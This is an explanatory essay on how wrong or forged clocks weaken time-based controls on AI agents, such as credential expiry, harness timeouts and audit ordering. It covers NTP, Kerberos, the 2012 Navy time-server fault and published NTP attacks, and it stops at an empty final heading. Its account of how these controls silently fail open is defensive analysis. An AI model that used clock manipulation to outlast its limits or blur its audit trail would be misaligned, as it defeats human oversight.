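# Trusted time as a hidden assumption in runtime controls for autonomous agents

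## How computers keep time and which controls on agents read the clock

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools, with little or no human action between steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and continues until it finishes or is stopped. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and applies limits to them. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's context; and control mechanisms, at least one of which must work whether or not the model complies. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex CLI, both meet this definition.

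Many controls on agents depend on time. For example, a credential expires at noon, an approval lapses after an hour, or a run ends after thirty minutes. Software enforces these limits by comparing a stored time with a clock. Even if the rule and the code are correct, the control will fail if the clock is wrong by more than the rule allows.

### The wall clock and the monotonic clock

A computer's timekeeping usually starts with a quartz crystal. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) surveys how computers build a clock from it. The crystal produces a regular signal, and a hardware counter counts the cycles since power-up. The operating system turns the count into a date, using the crystal's frequency and a current time fetched from the network. Because the frequency varies with temperature and other conditions, the clock drifts from true time.

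Most computers correct that drift by setting their clocks over a network with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The standard, *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010), allows by default for a drift of 15 parts per million, or about 1.3 seconds a day. At that rate, a computer that loses its time source for a month ends up about 40 seconds off.

Operating systems offer programs two kinds of clock. The wall clock gives the date and time. On Linux, according to Arch Linux's *clock_getres(2)*, a program with the right privileges can set it, which can make it jump. The monotonic clock counts elapsed time from an arbitrary starting point, which on Linux is when the machine booted. No program can set it, it never runs backwards, and it doesn't give the date.

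Computers have a monotonic clock because the wall clock is unreliable for measuring elapsed time. Go's *Proposal*, a design document for the programming language Go, gives the example of a leap second, an extra second occasionally added to the world's standard time (UTC) to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. Most computers handle it by repeating a second. A program that reads the wall clock at 23:59:59.995, and again ten milliseconds later, may then get 23:59:59.005. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives an elapsed time of minus 990 milliseconds. Go's *Package time* therefore states the general rule that the wall clock is for telling time and the monotonic clock is for measuring it.

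Following the rule prevents many problems, but not all of them, because a monotonic reading has no meaning outside the running program that took it. If one computer issues a credential and another checks it, the credential has to carry a date, and the second computer has to read its wall clock. A program can also end up using the wall clock on a single machine. Go drops the monotonic part of a time whenever a program saves it or sends it elsewhere, and later comparisons use the wall clock. A harness that stores a deadline on disk and reloads it after a restart therefore switches from the monotonic clock to the wall clock, perhaps without its programmer realising.

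The other complication is that the Linux monotonic clock does not count time while the machine is suspended. In the sample output in Arch Linux's manual, the monotonic clock reads about 14 hours 33 minutes, while a related clock that includes suspension reads 20 hours 11 minutes. A thirty-minute limit on an agent, measured on the monotonic clock, can therefore last overnight if somebody closes the laptop.

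Software that finds the wall clock wrong has two ways to correct it. It can step the clock, which means setting it to the right time at once. Or it can slew it, running the clock slightly fast or slow until the error has gone. University of Delaware's *Clock State Machine* (2011) describes how ntpd, the reference program for NTP, chooses between them:

- If the error is below 128 milliseconds, ntpd slews the clock.
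- If the error is larger, ntpd first ignores it, since a congested network can produce a false reading. If the error persists for 300 seconds, ntpd steps the clock.
- If the error exceeds 1,000 seconds, ntpd assumes that something is badly wrong and exits with a message to the operator. A start-up option lets it accept an error of any size on the first correction only.

Slewing is gentle but very slow. At the fixed rate of 500 parts per million, removing one second of error takes about 33 minutes, and removing ten minutes would take two weeks. Stepping is quick, but a backward step makes the same minutes occur twice. In its manual for chrony, another NTP program, Debian advises against stepping on most Unix systems because many programs rely on time that only moves forwards. Slewing also affects the monotonic clock, but the effect is harmless here because a limit of 1,800 seconds is off by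 less than one second at 500 parts per million.

### How NTP works

NTP arranges computers in layers called strata. Stratum 1 servers get the time directly from a reference clock, such as an atomic clock or a satellite receiver. Stratum 2 servers get it from stratum 1, stratum 3 servers get it from stratum 2, and so on down to the laptops and cloud machines that agents run on. Errors tend to grow with each layer.

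One exchange between a client and a server produces four timestamps. The client notes its own time when it sends the request (t1). The server notes its time when the request arrives (t2) and again when the reply leaves (t3). The client notes its time when the reply arrives (t4). From these the client computes

offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

delay = (t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)

The offset is the amount by which the server's clock is ahead of the client's. The delay is the total time the two messages spent on the network, excluding the time the server took to answer.

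Suppose the client's clock is two seconds slow, each message takes 40 milliseconds to travel, and the server needs 10 milliseconds to reply. The client sends its request when its clock reads 12:00:00.000. The server's clock reads 12:00:02.040 when the request arrives and 12:00:02.050 when the reply leaves. The client's clock reads 12:00:00.090 when the reply arrives. The offset is (2.040 + 1.960) / 2 = 2.000 seconds, so the client must move its clock forward by two seconds. The delay is 0.090 − 0.010 = 0.080 seconds.

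The answer was exactly right because the request and the reply took equally long. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) sets out the derivation, which assumes equal travel times. If the request takes a seconds and the reply takes b seconds, then t2 − t1 equals the true offset plus a, and t3 − t4 equals the true offset minus b. Their average is the true offset plus (a − b) / 2. If the request in the example had taken 70 milliseconds and the reply 10, the client would have computed an offset of 2.030 seconds, with the same delay of 0.080. The error from unequal travel times is therefore at most half the delay. It is small over the public internet, where USNO's *Network Time Protocol* puts typical accuracy at 1 to 30 milliseconds.

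A server with the wrong time is a much larger problem, and the formulas don't protect against it. If the server's clock is ten minutes slow, t2 and t3 are both ten minutes too early. The error cancels out of the delay, which looks normal, but shifts the offset by the full ten minutes. Servers with wrong clocks are also common. When Malhotra and colleagues scanned the internet in April 2015, about 10.1 million addresses answered as NTP servers, and 1.7 million of them were off by at least ten seconds.

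NTP deals with bad servers by comparing several. For each server, the client computes a range within which the true offset should lie, which is the measured offset plus or minus the largest error that the delay and the age of the measurement could cause. It then looks for an interval where the ranges of a majority of servers overlap. The standard calls servers outside that interval falsetickers. The client discards them and combines the rest. If three servers put the offset near two seconds and a fourth puts it near minus ten minutes, the client ignores the fourth. If the client finds no majority, it does not adjust its clock.

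A client's ability to detect a wrong time depends on how many servers it uses, and *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices* (Reilly, Stenn and Sibold, 2019) recommends at least four. With one server, any fault passes straight to the client. If a client has two and they disagree, it cannot tell which is right. Three can cope with the loss of one, but then only two remain. Even four can deadlock, as happened to many clients around the leap second of June 2015. Some operators had spread the extra second over several hours while others had inserted it at once, so two of a client's servers contradicted the other two.

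Not every client follows this advice. The standard's default accepts a single surviving server, and Malhotra and colleagues noted that one version of Apple's desktop operating system came with only one configured. Even with several servers, comparing them finds the true time only if most of them have it. If all of a client's sources were ten minutes slow, they would agree, and the client would step its clock back by ten minutes, which is below ntpd's threshold for giving up. Researchers have also found ways to shift a client's time, which a later section covers.

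### Where the top servers get their time

Atomic clocks in national laboratories are at the top of the system. The United States Naval Observatory (USNO) averages dozens of them to produce the reference time for the US military. It also monitors Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites and supplies timing corrections for them. According to *Relativistic Time Modeling for Lunar Positioning Navigation and Timing* (2025), GPS operators keep the system's time within one microsecond of USNO time, apart from a known whole number of seconds.

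Satellites then carry this time to anyone with a receiver. A GPS timing receiver at a known location is accurate to about 2 to 10 nanoseconds, and *Quantum Protocols for Time Synchronisation and Distribution* (2026) describes local clocks steered by GPS as the most common high-accuracy time reference in commercial and infrastructure use. Many stratum 1 servers therefore get their time from a faint radio signal. Errors in satellite time have been both accidental and deliberate, as a later section describes.

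Most computers don't get the time directly from a laboratory. Google, Apple and Microsoft run their own time servers, as *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) notes, while many small Linux devices use the NTP Pool, a worldwide collection of volunteer-run servers. Anyone with an email address can add a server to the pool. Reilly and colleagues judge the pool's time to be generally good but note that it isn't guaranteed.

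Several time servers on a client's list may depend on the same clock. *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (Sherman, 2025) reports that a single caesium clock supplied all the internet time servers at the Gaithersburg campus of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A client that listed four of those servers therefore had only one source of time. The clock failed on 6 December 2025 and jumped by about 10 milliseconds, but NIST's servers in Colorado were independent and unaffected. Reilly and colleagues therefore ask for many, diverse sources, with diversity extending to the chips and firmware inside the receivers.

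The errors in such incidents can be tiny. Later that month, a power failure disturbed NIST's site in Boulder, Colorado. NIST's *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) put the resulting error at no more than five microseconds, compared with an uncertainty of about a millisecond for any time sent over the internet. Controls on agents typically work in seconds, minutes or hours, so the threat to them is a grossly wrong clock, and the cause may lie anywhere between the laboratory and the machine that reads the clock.

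### The controls that read a clock

Six kinds of control on agents compare a time with a clock. The examples are typical uses.

| Control | What the software compares | Example on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The end date of a permission with the present time | An agent's access token for a customer database stops working at 12:05 |
| Freshness | The time stamped on a message with the present time | A storage service rejects an agent's request if its timestamp is more than 15 minutes out |
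| Rate limit | A number of actions with the time they took | An agent may send at most 20 emails an hour |
| Timeout or heartbeat | The time since a start, or since the last signal, with a limit | A harness stops a run after 30 minutes; an agent loses permission to trade when its supervisor has sent no signal for a minute |
| Permitted hours | The time of day with a schedule | An agent may change a live website only on weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00 |
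| Order of events | The timestamps of two log entries | An auditor checks that a manager approved a payment before the agent made it |

Rate limits, timeouts and heartbeats depend on elapsed time. If one program on one machine does all the measuring, it can use the monotonic clock, which changes to the date don't affect. The other controls depend on the current date and time, so they need the wall clock.

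Research on coding agents routinely uses timeouts. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) limited every run of Claude Code and Codex CLI to 1,800 seconds. Changing the computer's clock can affect such a limit, depending on how the programmer set the timer. On Linux, a timer set for an interval ("in 1,800 seconds") still runs for that long if somebody changes the wall clock, but a timer set for a moment ("at 12:30") goes off when the changed clock reaches that time.

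Some limits don't need a clock because they count money or turns instead of time. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, capped Claude Code at $6 a run and Codex CLI at 120 turns. Such caps can't fully replace time limits, because an agent that waits for hours on a hung command spends no money and takes no turns.

Freshness is assurance that a message was made recently. It guards against replay, in which someone resends an old, genuine message so that the receiver accepts it a second time. Malhotra and colleagues gave the example of Amazon's storage service S3, which at the time accepted requests whose timestamps lay within a 15-minute window. A clock is avoidable here too. The receiver can send a nonce, a value it uses only once, and accept only a reply that contains it. This requires an extra message, and the receiver must be able to contact the sender.

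The order of events is the least obvious entry in the table, because the software doesn't allow or refuse anything when it writes the log. The log acts as a control only later, when somebody reads it. Nasrullah and Anwar explain that a database cannot tell which of two requests came first if they arrive closer together than the uncertainty of its clock. Some databases, including Google's Spanner, wait out the uncertainty before proceeding. A log of an agent's work often combines entries from several machines. If the approval server's clock is three minutes fast, a payment made one minute after approval will seem to have been made two minutes before it, and an auditor may accuse the agent of acting without permission. If the clock is three minutes slow, a payment made before approval can look authorised.

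### When a credential really expires

In an expiry check, the verifier is the party that checks a credential and decides whether it is still valid. It reads its own wall clock and compares the reading with the date on the credential. It may also allow some leeway, meaning extra time past expiry to tolerate small clock errors. If its clock is behind true time, the holder of the credential gains that lag as well:

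last moment of acceptance, in true time = expiry + leeway + the verifier's lag

The database token in the table expires at 12:05. If the verifier allows one minute of leeway and its clock is ten minutes slow, it accepts the token until its own clock reads 12:06, which is 12:16 true time. The verifier stamps its log entries from the same slow clock, so the log shows nothing unusual. A query that the agent made at 12:15 is recorded as happening at 12:05, within the token's life.

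A fast clock makes the lag negative. If the verifier's clock is ten minutes ahead, the token stops working at 11:56. If the clock has stopped, the lag grows by a second every second and the token never expires. If the clock steps backwards, a token that the verifier has already refused can become valid again.

One minute of leeway is generous for the errors it is meant to cover. A clock that drifts by 1.3 seconds a day would take about 46 days to use it up. Leeway does not help when someone has set the clock wrong or the clock follows a wrong source, and it makes every credential valid for longer.

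The rule depends on the written expiry being correct, which it may not be. An issuer often calculates the expiry by adding a lifetime to the reading of its own clock. If that clock is also ten minutes slow, the issuer writes 11:55 when it means 12:05. The two errors cancel, and the verifier refuses the token from 12:06 true time, as it should. Machines that share a wrong time source can therefore work together without any sign of trouble. The credential is accepted for too long when the issuer's clock is correct and the verifier's is slow, or when the issuer's clock is fast and the verifier's is correct.

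The shorter a credential's life, the smaller the clock error that matters. According to Malhotra and colleagues, an attacker would have to shift a clock by years to undermine the certificates that identify websites, but only by minutes to undermine services that check a timestamp on each request. Short-lived credentials are attractive for agents because a stolen one soon becomes useless, but they make the control more dependent on the clock. A clock that is ten minutes behind triples the life of a five-minute token, though it hardly affects a certificate that is good for a year.

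### Failing open, failing closed and failing silently

When a control breaks, it fails open if it permits what it should refuse, and fails closed if it refuses what it should permit. For example, a browser can ask an online service whether the issuer of a website's certificate has revoked it. Malhotra and colleagues noted that several major browsers failed open, accepting the certificate as valid when they could not reach the service. One of the NIST servers at Gaithersburg failed closed when it detected the jump in its atomic clock and stopped giving out the time.

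A failure is silent if the control reports normal operation while no longer working. A control can fail open with or without a warning, often depending on where someone set an alarm threshold. Other servers at Gaithersburg kept distributing time that was 10 milliseconds off because the error was too small to trigger their automatic response. That was defensible because ordinary NTP users see errors of that size anyway, and Sherman intended to switch the servers off if the error grew significantly.

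For expiry, the kind of failure depends largely on whether the verifier's clock is ahead or behind. If it is ahead, the verifier fails closed, and people tend to notice because the agent's requests return errors and its task stalls. If it is behind, the verifier fails open, and the agent keeps working as before, so nobody has a reason to complain. The verifier's own log is consistent with its decision, so the error can be found only by comparison with a second clock. For instance, the log on the agent's machine shows 12:15 for the query that the verifier stamped 12:05.

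## Kerberos and the Navy time servers that said it was 2000

Kerberos is a login protocol from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, uses it to establish who is asking for a file or a database. An agent that works on a company network under an employee's account logs in the same way. Kerberos uses timestamps to distinguish new messages from old ones, so it works only if the machines' clocks roughly agree. Researchers began to warn about this dependence in 1990. In 2012, two US Navy time servers gave out the year as 2000, and logins stopped working at some organisations.

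### How Kerberos checks freshness

In Kerberos, a central server holds a secret key for every user and service. In Active Directory, domain controllers do this job. To open a file on a file server, the user's computer (the client) first asks the central server for a ticket. *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System* (Bellovin and Merritt, 1990) lists the ticket's contents: the names of the client and the file server, the client's network address, the time of issue, a lifetime, and a new session key for the two machines to share. The central server encrypts the ticket with the file server's secret key, so only the file server can read it, and sends the client a separate copy of the session key.

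An eavesdropper on the network could copy the ticket and present it later, so the client sends an authenticator with it. This is a short message containing the client's name, address and current time, encrypted with the session key. The file server decrypts the ticket to get the session key, uses that key to decrypt the authenticator, and compares the time in it with its own clock. If the two times differ by more than a set tolerance, the server refuses the request. An eavesdropper can copy the authenticator too, but can't write a new one without the session key.

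The tolerance is usually five minutes. MIT's *Clock Skew*, part of the Kerberos manual, gives a default of 300 seconds. Microsoft's *Maximum tolerance for computer clock synchronization* gives the same default, though an administrator can choose anything from 1 to 99,999 minutes, which is more than two months. The figure has hardly changed in decades, and a US military security rule still requires five minutes or less, according to STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2025 computer clock synchronization tolerance must be limited* (2026). If a client sends an authenticator at 10:00 and all the clocks are right, a copy will pass until 10:05 and fail after that.

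A shorter tolerance would leave less time for replay, and Davis and Geer (1995) noted in *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift* that time services could already keep clocks to within much less than five minutes of each other. But more genuine requests would fail when clocks drift, and Microsoft's *Setting Clock Synchronization Tolerance to Prevent Replay Attacks* also warns of extra authentication traffic. According to MIT, a limit is also needed because without one, an intruder could set their own computer's clock back and keep using an expired ticket.

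### Timestamps or nonces

Kerberos descends from a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978, in which the client used the session key to answer a nonce from the file server. A correct answer proves that the client has the key, but not that the key is new. Someone who had stolen an old session key could present its ticket and answer correctly.

Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols*, proposed putting a timestamp in the ticket so that the file server could refuse an old key. The timestamp could also replace the exchange of nonces, so the protocol would need fewer messages. Clocks accurate to the nearest minute would be good enough. MIT followed this advice when it built Kerberos in the mid-1980s. But Davis and Geer point out that Denning and Sacco did not discuss how to protect the process that sets the clocks.

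Bellovin and Merritt thought this a serious omission. Kerberos is meant to prove who sent a message, yet it relied on a time server, and some of the time protocols then in use did not authenticate their messages. Someone who gave the file server a false time could get it to accept an old authenticator. Kerberos therefore requires trust in a time server as well as in the client, the file server and the central server. They still believed that adding Kerberos would make almost any network significantly more secure.

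Bellovin and Merritt also objected to the five-minute window. Supporters of the design had argued that nobody was likely to reuse an authenticator in so short a time, but Bellovin and Merritt answered that an intruder would prepare the attack before copying the authenticator.

The standard reply to this objection is a replay cache, a list of every authenticator the file server has accepted in the last five minutes, which it uses to reject repeats. MIT's original design required such a cache, but nobody had implemented one when Bellovin and Merritt wrote. One obstacle was that Unix servers typically start a separate process for each connection, and those processes share no memory to hold the list. Another was that a legitimate client may resend a request when it gets no answer, and the server would treat the second copy as an attack. Even a working cache catches only copies sent within the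 five minutes. If the server's clock goes back by an hour, an hour-old authenticator looks new again, but the cache has already discarded its record of it.

Bellovin and Merritt's remedy was to let any service insist on a nonce. This removes the clock from the freshness check, but it adds two messages each time a client uses a ticket, and the server has to keep track of the challenges it has sent. MIT adopted part of the idea in a draft of version 5, the version that Active Directory uses. The draft added a nonce to the client's exchange with the central server and let services demand one. Neuman, Yu and colleagues (2005) later published the standard for version 5 as *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*.

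Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) defended timestamps in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, arguing that a protocol needs them to let a client log in repeatedly without contacting the central server each time. This seems right. A nonce can replace the time in the authenticator, but a reusable ticket has to expire, and the file server needs a clock to check whether it has.

Davis and Geer looked for a compromise. They argued that the danger comes when a machine first joins the network. A computer restarting after a power failure can't rely on its clock, so an attacker who replayed the previous day's traffic could get it to accept an old session key. One exchange with a nonce at start-up would prevent this, because the reply proves that the ticket is new and the ticket contains the current time.

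After that, a client doesn't have to correct its clock. If a laptop's clock reads 9:40 when it receives a ticket that the central server issued at 10:00, the laptop can add twenty minutes to every timestamp it sends. The paper argues that a server that has started safely can trust its own clock from then on, but this holds only if the server's time source stays correct.

Li Gong's *A Security Risk of Depending on Synchronized Clocks* (1992) describes the risk of a sender whose clock is fast, whereas earlier warnings were mostly about servers with slow clocks. If a client's clock is an hour ahead, its messages are timestamped an hour in the future. An attacker who can intercept one can hold it back and send it when that time comes. Correcting the client's clock in the meantime doesn't prevent this, because the message still contains the wrong time.

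A replay cache that lists only the messages the server has accepted may not catch such a message either. *Kerberos Clock Synchronization* (Weber, 2003), a draft proposal for an internet standard, requires applications that rely on a replay cache to ensure that nobody can send an authenticator before it is valid and then replay it successfully once it is.

### 19 November 2012

On 19 November 2012, two of the U.S. Naval Observatory's public time servers, tick and tock, gave the year as 2000. *Fixing When Your Domain Traveled Back In Time*, a customer guide by Microsoft engineer Morowczynski (2012), places the fault between 21:07 and 21:59 UTC.

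Network operators discussed the problem in mailing-list threads titled *NTP Issues Today*. Bicknell (2012) posted a log in which both servers, tick and tock, were off by −378,691,200 seconds and a fraction. That is 4,383 days, or exactly twelve years with three leap days, so the servers had the right day, month and time to within a second, but the wrong year. The network delay in the log was an ordinary 88 milliseconds, so the timing of the messages did not reveal the fault.

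The cause is less certain. Bambenek (2012), in *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set*, wrote the next day that a server at the observatory had reverted to 2000 after a reboot. Rebooting one server would not by itself explain why two were wrong. Tharp (2012), in the thread *Year 2000?*, quoted a post by Magnus Danielson, who attributed the failure to an error common to both servers and thought separate links to the observatory's clocks might have prevented it.

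Active Directory could spread the wrong year through a whole organisation. One domain controller takes the time from outside, the other controllers follow it, and the remaining computers follow the controllers. Kerberos only requires the clocks to agree with each other, so it might have kept working if they had all moved to 2000 at once. But machines check the time at different moments, and some ignore large changes, so a client could still be set to 2012 while a file server was set to 2000, a gap of 6.3 million minutes.

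Rao (2012) reported that several servers' clocks had gone back to 2000 and that Active Directory logins had broken. Scott Voll, another operator, quoted in Chadwick (2012), had to reboot everything after correcting the time and called it a "Major outage". According to Microsoft's *Revenge of Y2K and other news*, many customers' domain controllers went back to 2000. The symptoms Morowczynski listed included "access denied" when users tried to open a file server.

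Some of the damage remained after the clocks were corrected. Domain controllers copy account changes to one another. A controller stops copying from a partner if their last successful copy was too long ago, by default 60 or 180 days, because the partner may still hold accounts that the others have deleted. Some controllers had recorded their last successful copy as 19 November 2000. With their clocks corrected, they calculated that twelve years had passed and stopped copying.

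Administrators had to override this check by hand. Morowczynski warned them to first confirm that a setting to stop deleted entries from returning was on, or to remove any such entries. Deleting an account withdraws its permissions, so a careless repair could have restored them, and a control that had failed closed would then have failed open.

### Which machines kept the right time

Bicknell's server had enough other sources to identify tick and tock as wrong, and it ignored them. Haynes's test server used only those two, and its clock moved to 2000 (Haynes, 2012). Tick and tock agreed with each other, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

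A client with tick, tock and two good servers would have had no majority and would have left its clock alone. That would have done little harm over 52 minutes, since a typical clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in that time. With a third good server, the client would have had a majority for the correct time. The Navy's two servers gave the same wrong year, so they amounted to only one independent source.

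Rao's report fits this explanation less easily, because the machines in it used time servers run by Microsoft and NIST. Bambenek says other time sources picked up the wrong year and passed it on, so it may have reached these machines indirectly. Chadwick complained the next day that nobody affected had posted logs good enough to settle such questions.

Chadwick was also surprised that any machine running ntpd had moved, since ntpd exits if the error exceeds 1,000 seconds. Menscher (2012) worked out a likely sequence of steps, each reasonable by itself, from logs that operators had posted. ntpd detected the twelve-year error and exited, and the operating system restarted it. Many systems start ntpd with the option that accepts an error of any size on the first correction, so when it restarted, it set the clock to 2000.

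Windows has its own setting to limit clock changes, and the default depended on the version. Domain controllers running Windows Server 2003 had no limit set, so they accepted the year 2000. From Windows Server 2008 onwards, domain controllers ignored any time more than 48 hours from their own. Morowczynski's *Did Your Active Directory Domain Time Just Jump To The Year 2000?* (2012), written on the night of the fault, gave a missing limit as a suspected cause. The later guide instructed administrators to set a limit on every server that still had the right time.

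Microsoft's *How to configure the Windows Time service against a large time offset* explains the 48-hour limit. A daylight-saving bug can make a clock wrong by one hour, an AM/PM mix-up by 12 hours, and a wrong date by 24 hours. A lower limit than these would stop a machine from correcting the errors. For stand-alone computers, where the default is 15 hours, Microsoft advises a limit of an hour or less. Domain computers that aren't controllers have no limit by default and depend on their domain controllers for the correct time.

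The limit doesn't apply while the time service is stopped or the machine is restarting, much as in the sequence Menscher described. It is also 576 times the Kerberos tolerance. It would have stopped a twelve-year jump, but a domain controller can still accept a one-hour error, which is enough to break logins between it and any machine with the right time.

### The power failure at Boulder

The error at NIST's Boulder site in December 2025 was far smaller, at most five microseconds. The site lost mains power during high winds at about 22:23 UTC on 17 December. A backup generator took over but failed after running continuously for two days. According to NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025), batteries then kept the clocks running for about two hours until staff started another generator.

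NIST told users about the problem while it was happening, through a public mailing list. Its first notice (NIST, 2025) named six affected servers and announced a plan to switch them off so that they would not give out the wrong time. On 21 December, NIST explained that the servers had stayed on because staff had regained some of their monitoring and the error looked small and stable. The next day, it reported in a final message that staff had brought the time back to within a few nanoseconds. In 2012, by contrast, operators had worked out much of what was happening from each other's posts, and one wondered whether a large attack on infrastructure had begun.

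Five microseconds could not have affected a Kerberos login, because the five-minute tolerance is 60 million times larger. Only users with high-precision links to the laboratory had reason to care. Some of the direct optical-fibre links were affected, and NIST planned to contact their users separately.

### Errors that stop logins and errors that let old messages pass

The Navy's error was more than a million times the Kerberos tolerance. It stopped logins, and people were asking about it on mailing lists within hours. Bellovin, Merritt and Gong were worried about clock errors that let an old message through. Whether an error stops logins or lets an old message through depends on its size and direction. The table assumes that the client's clock is right, the tolerance is five minutes and the file server has no replay cache.

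| File server's clock | New, genuine message | Copy of that message |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | Accepted until 5 minutes old |
| 4 minutes fast | Accepted | Accepted until 1 minute old |
| 4 minutes slow | Accepted | Accepted until 9 minutes old |
| 10 minutes fast | Refused | Refused |
| 10 minutes slow | Refused | Accepted between 5 and 15 minutes old |
| 12 years slow | Refused | Refused |

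A clock that is four minutes slow causes a silent failure. Everybody logs in as usual, but a copied message stays usable for almost twice as long as it should. When the clock is ten minutes slow, old copies still pass but genuine users can't log in, so somebody will probably check the clock.

Kerberos has this partial protection because it refuses timestamps that are too far ahead or too far behind. As long as clients with the right time can log in, the server is at most five minutes slow and any copy it accepts is at most ten minutes old. A simple expiry check has no such limit. A verifier whose clock is a day slow accepts credentials for a day after they expire, without refusing any valid ones.

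The protection depends on genuine users noticing the problem, and a machine that has just restarted may not have any users yet. It is also weak evidence of whether anyone exploited the fault in 2012. The operators' posts and Microsoft's notices report failed logins but no intrusions. However, a successful replay would have looked like an ordinary login.

Gong's problem can continue after the faulty clock is corrected. If a client's clock is an hour fast, a server with the right time refuses its message, but a copy of that message becomes valid an hour later even if somebody has corrected the clock by then. In 2012 the clocks went back to 2000, so the affected machines sent messages that were already out of date. But Morowczynski wrote that over the previous ten years Microsoft's support staff had seen customers' clocks jump both backwards and forwards, by anything from days to decades. After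 a forward jump, correcting the clock does not stop a saved message from becoming valid when its date arrives. Weber's draft mentions changing the server's key, after which the server can no longer decrypt the old ticket and will refuse the message whatever its date.

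## Published attacks on the Network Time Protocol

The Navy's servers gave out the wrong year by accident, but an attacker can cause the same kind of error by sending a computer false NTP replies. Researchers published several ways to do this between 2014 and 2020. They tested these attacks on their own machines, using software from those years, and developers have since fixed some of the flaws.

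### Why attackers could forge NTP messages

Version 4 of NTP lets a client check cryptographically that a reply came from its own server, but Malhotra and colleagues found that hardly anyone used the feature. One method needs a secret key shared by the client and server. Somebody has to install the key by hand, which is impractical for a public server with thousands of unknown clients, and NIST gave keys only to users who registered by post or fax. The other method, Autokey, doesn't need a shared key, but many public servers didn't support it, and in 2015 a lead developer of ntpd told people to stop using it. According to the slides of a later talk, *Bypassing HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, NTP didn't support TLS, the encryption that protects websites, until 2020.

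Without authentication, an NTP client relies mainly on a timestamp to detect forged replies. It puts its own time in each request, the server copies that time into the reply, and the client rejects any reply where the two don't match. The timestamp therefore works as a nonce. An attacker who can see the request can copy the timestamp, but Malhotra and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can't see it has to guess one value out of about four billion.

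Researchers classify attacks on the Network Time Protocol by the attacker's position. An on-path attacker can read and change the messages between a client and its server, for example by running the Wi-Fi network the client uses. An off-path attacker can send messages from anywhere on the internet but can't see the client's traffic. An on-path position is harder to get, although attackers can sometimes divert traffic to themselves by corrupting name lookups or internet routes. Using several servers doesn't help against someone on the client's own network, who can forge the replies from all of them.

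### How far the clock has to move

A false time is usually one part of a larger attack. Malhotra and colleagues listed eight systems that an attacker could undermine by changing a clock, and how large a change each attack would need.

| System | Change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificates, which identify websites | Years | Set back, a browser accepts an old certificate whose key an attacker has obtained |
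| HSTS, a rule that a browser must use encryption | A year | Set forward, the rule expires |
| DNSSEC, which signs the internet's name records | Months | Set forward, valid signatures expire and names stop working; set back, old records pass as current |
| Stored answers to name lookups | Days | Set forward, the answers expire and servers must fetch them again |
| RPKI, which authorises internet routes | Days | Set forward and then back, a network accepts an outdated list of authorisations |
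| Bitcoin | Hours | A participant rejects a valid block of transactions or wastes work on an old one |
| Timestamped requests to online services | Minutes | A service accepts a replayed request |
| Kerberos | Minutes | A server accepts a replayed login |

A stolen key is normally useless once its certificate has expired, but it becomes useful again if the victim's clock is set back to a date when the certificate was valid. Malhotra and colleagues gave two possible dates: 2008, because a software bug had produced thousands of certificates with weak keys, and mid-2014, when more than 100,000 certificates were revoked because of the Heartbleed bug. To use a revoked certificate, the attacker would also have to stop the browser from learning of the revocation, which was fairly easy with browsers that accepted certificates when they couldn't check for revocation.

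The entries that require a clock error of only minutes matter most for agents, since an agent's requests to cloud services and company networks often carry timestamps. ntpd's limit of 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, gives agents little protection. A 16-minute error is within that limit but exceeds both the 15-minute window that Amazon's S3 used and the five-minute tolerance in Kerberos.

### Selvi's demonstration of an expiring browser rule

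A user who types a web address without "https" may begin with an unencrypted connection. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed in 2009 that an on-path attacker can then keep the whole visit unencrypted and read it. The industry responded with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which lets a website tell the browser to use only encrypted connections for a stated period, such as a year. The browser uses the computer's clock to decide when that period has ended.

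Selvi's *Bypassing HTTP Strict Transport Security* showed that an on-path attacker could end the HSTS period early. His tool answered the victim's NTP requests with a date far in the future. The computer moved its clock forward, the browser treated the HSTS rule as expired, and Marlinspike's attack worked again. After Selvi demonstrated this at a security conference in October 2014, Virus Bulletin's *Black Hat Europe* (2014) reported from the audience that HSTS was evidently no "silver bullet".

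None of the operating systems that Selvi examined authenticated its time messages, but some had clocks that were easier to change than others. Fedora Linux synchronised its clock every minute, and Ubuntu did so whenever it connected to a network. Apple's Mavericks accepted one very large change. Windows was the most resistant, because a desktop computer synchronised only once a week and ignored any change above 15 hours. However, unofficial guides advised users to synchronise every hour or even every five minutes. An attacker could move the clock of a computer set up that way to a distant date through a series of smaller changes.

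Browsers also come with a built-in list of sites that must always use encryption, and there was some disagreement about whether a false clock could defeat this protection. Selvi wrote that Chrome's entries lasted 1,000 days. Langley (2014), an engineer at Google, at first believed that they never expired, but then found a limit in the source code of ten weeks from the date of the browser's release build. Selvi (2014) replied that, as far as he remembered, the protection had survived a clock jump of 900 days and failed at 1,001. That doesn't fit a ten-week limit, and he allowed that he might have the number wrong. They agreed that Chrome's built-in entries could expire. Safari was the only browser Selvi tested whose entries appeared to have no end date.

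A fast clock usually makes an expiry check fail closed, but HSTS is a restriction, so when it expires early the browser allows connections it should refuse. A harness that bars an agent from some action until a given date would fail the same way. Anyone assessing a control therefore needs to know whether it expires a permission or a restriction.

Langley's fix for the underlying problem was to get the time over an authenticated connection. Parts of Google's ChromeOS already did this with a program that reads the time from a TLS server.

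### The Boston University study

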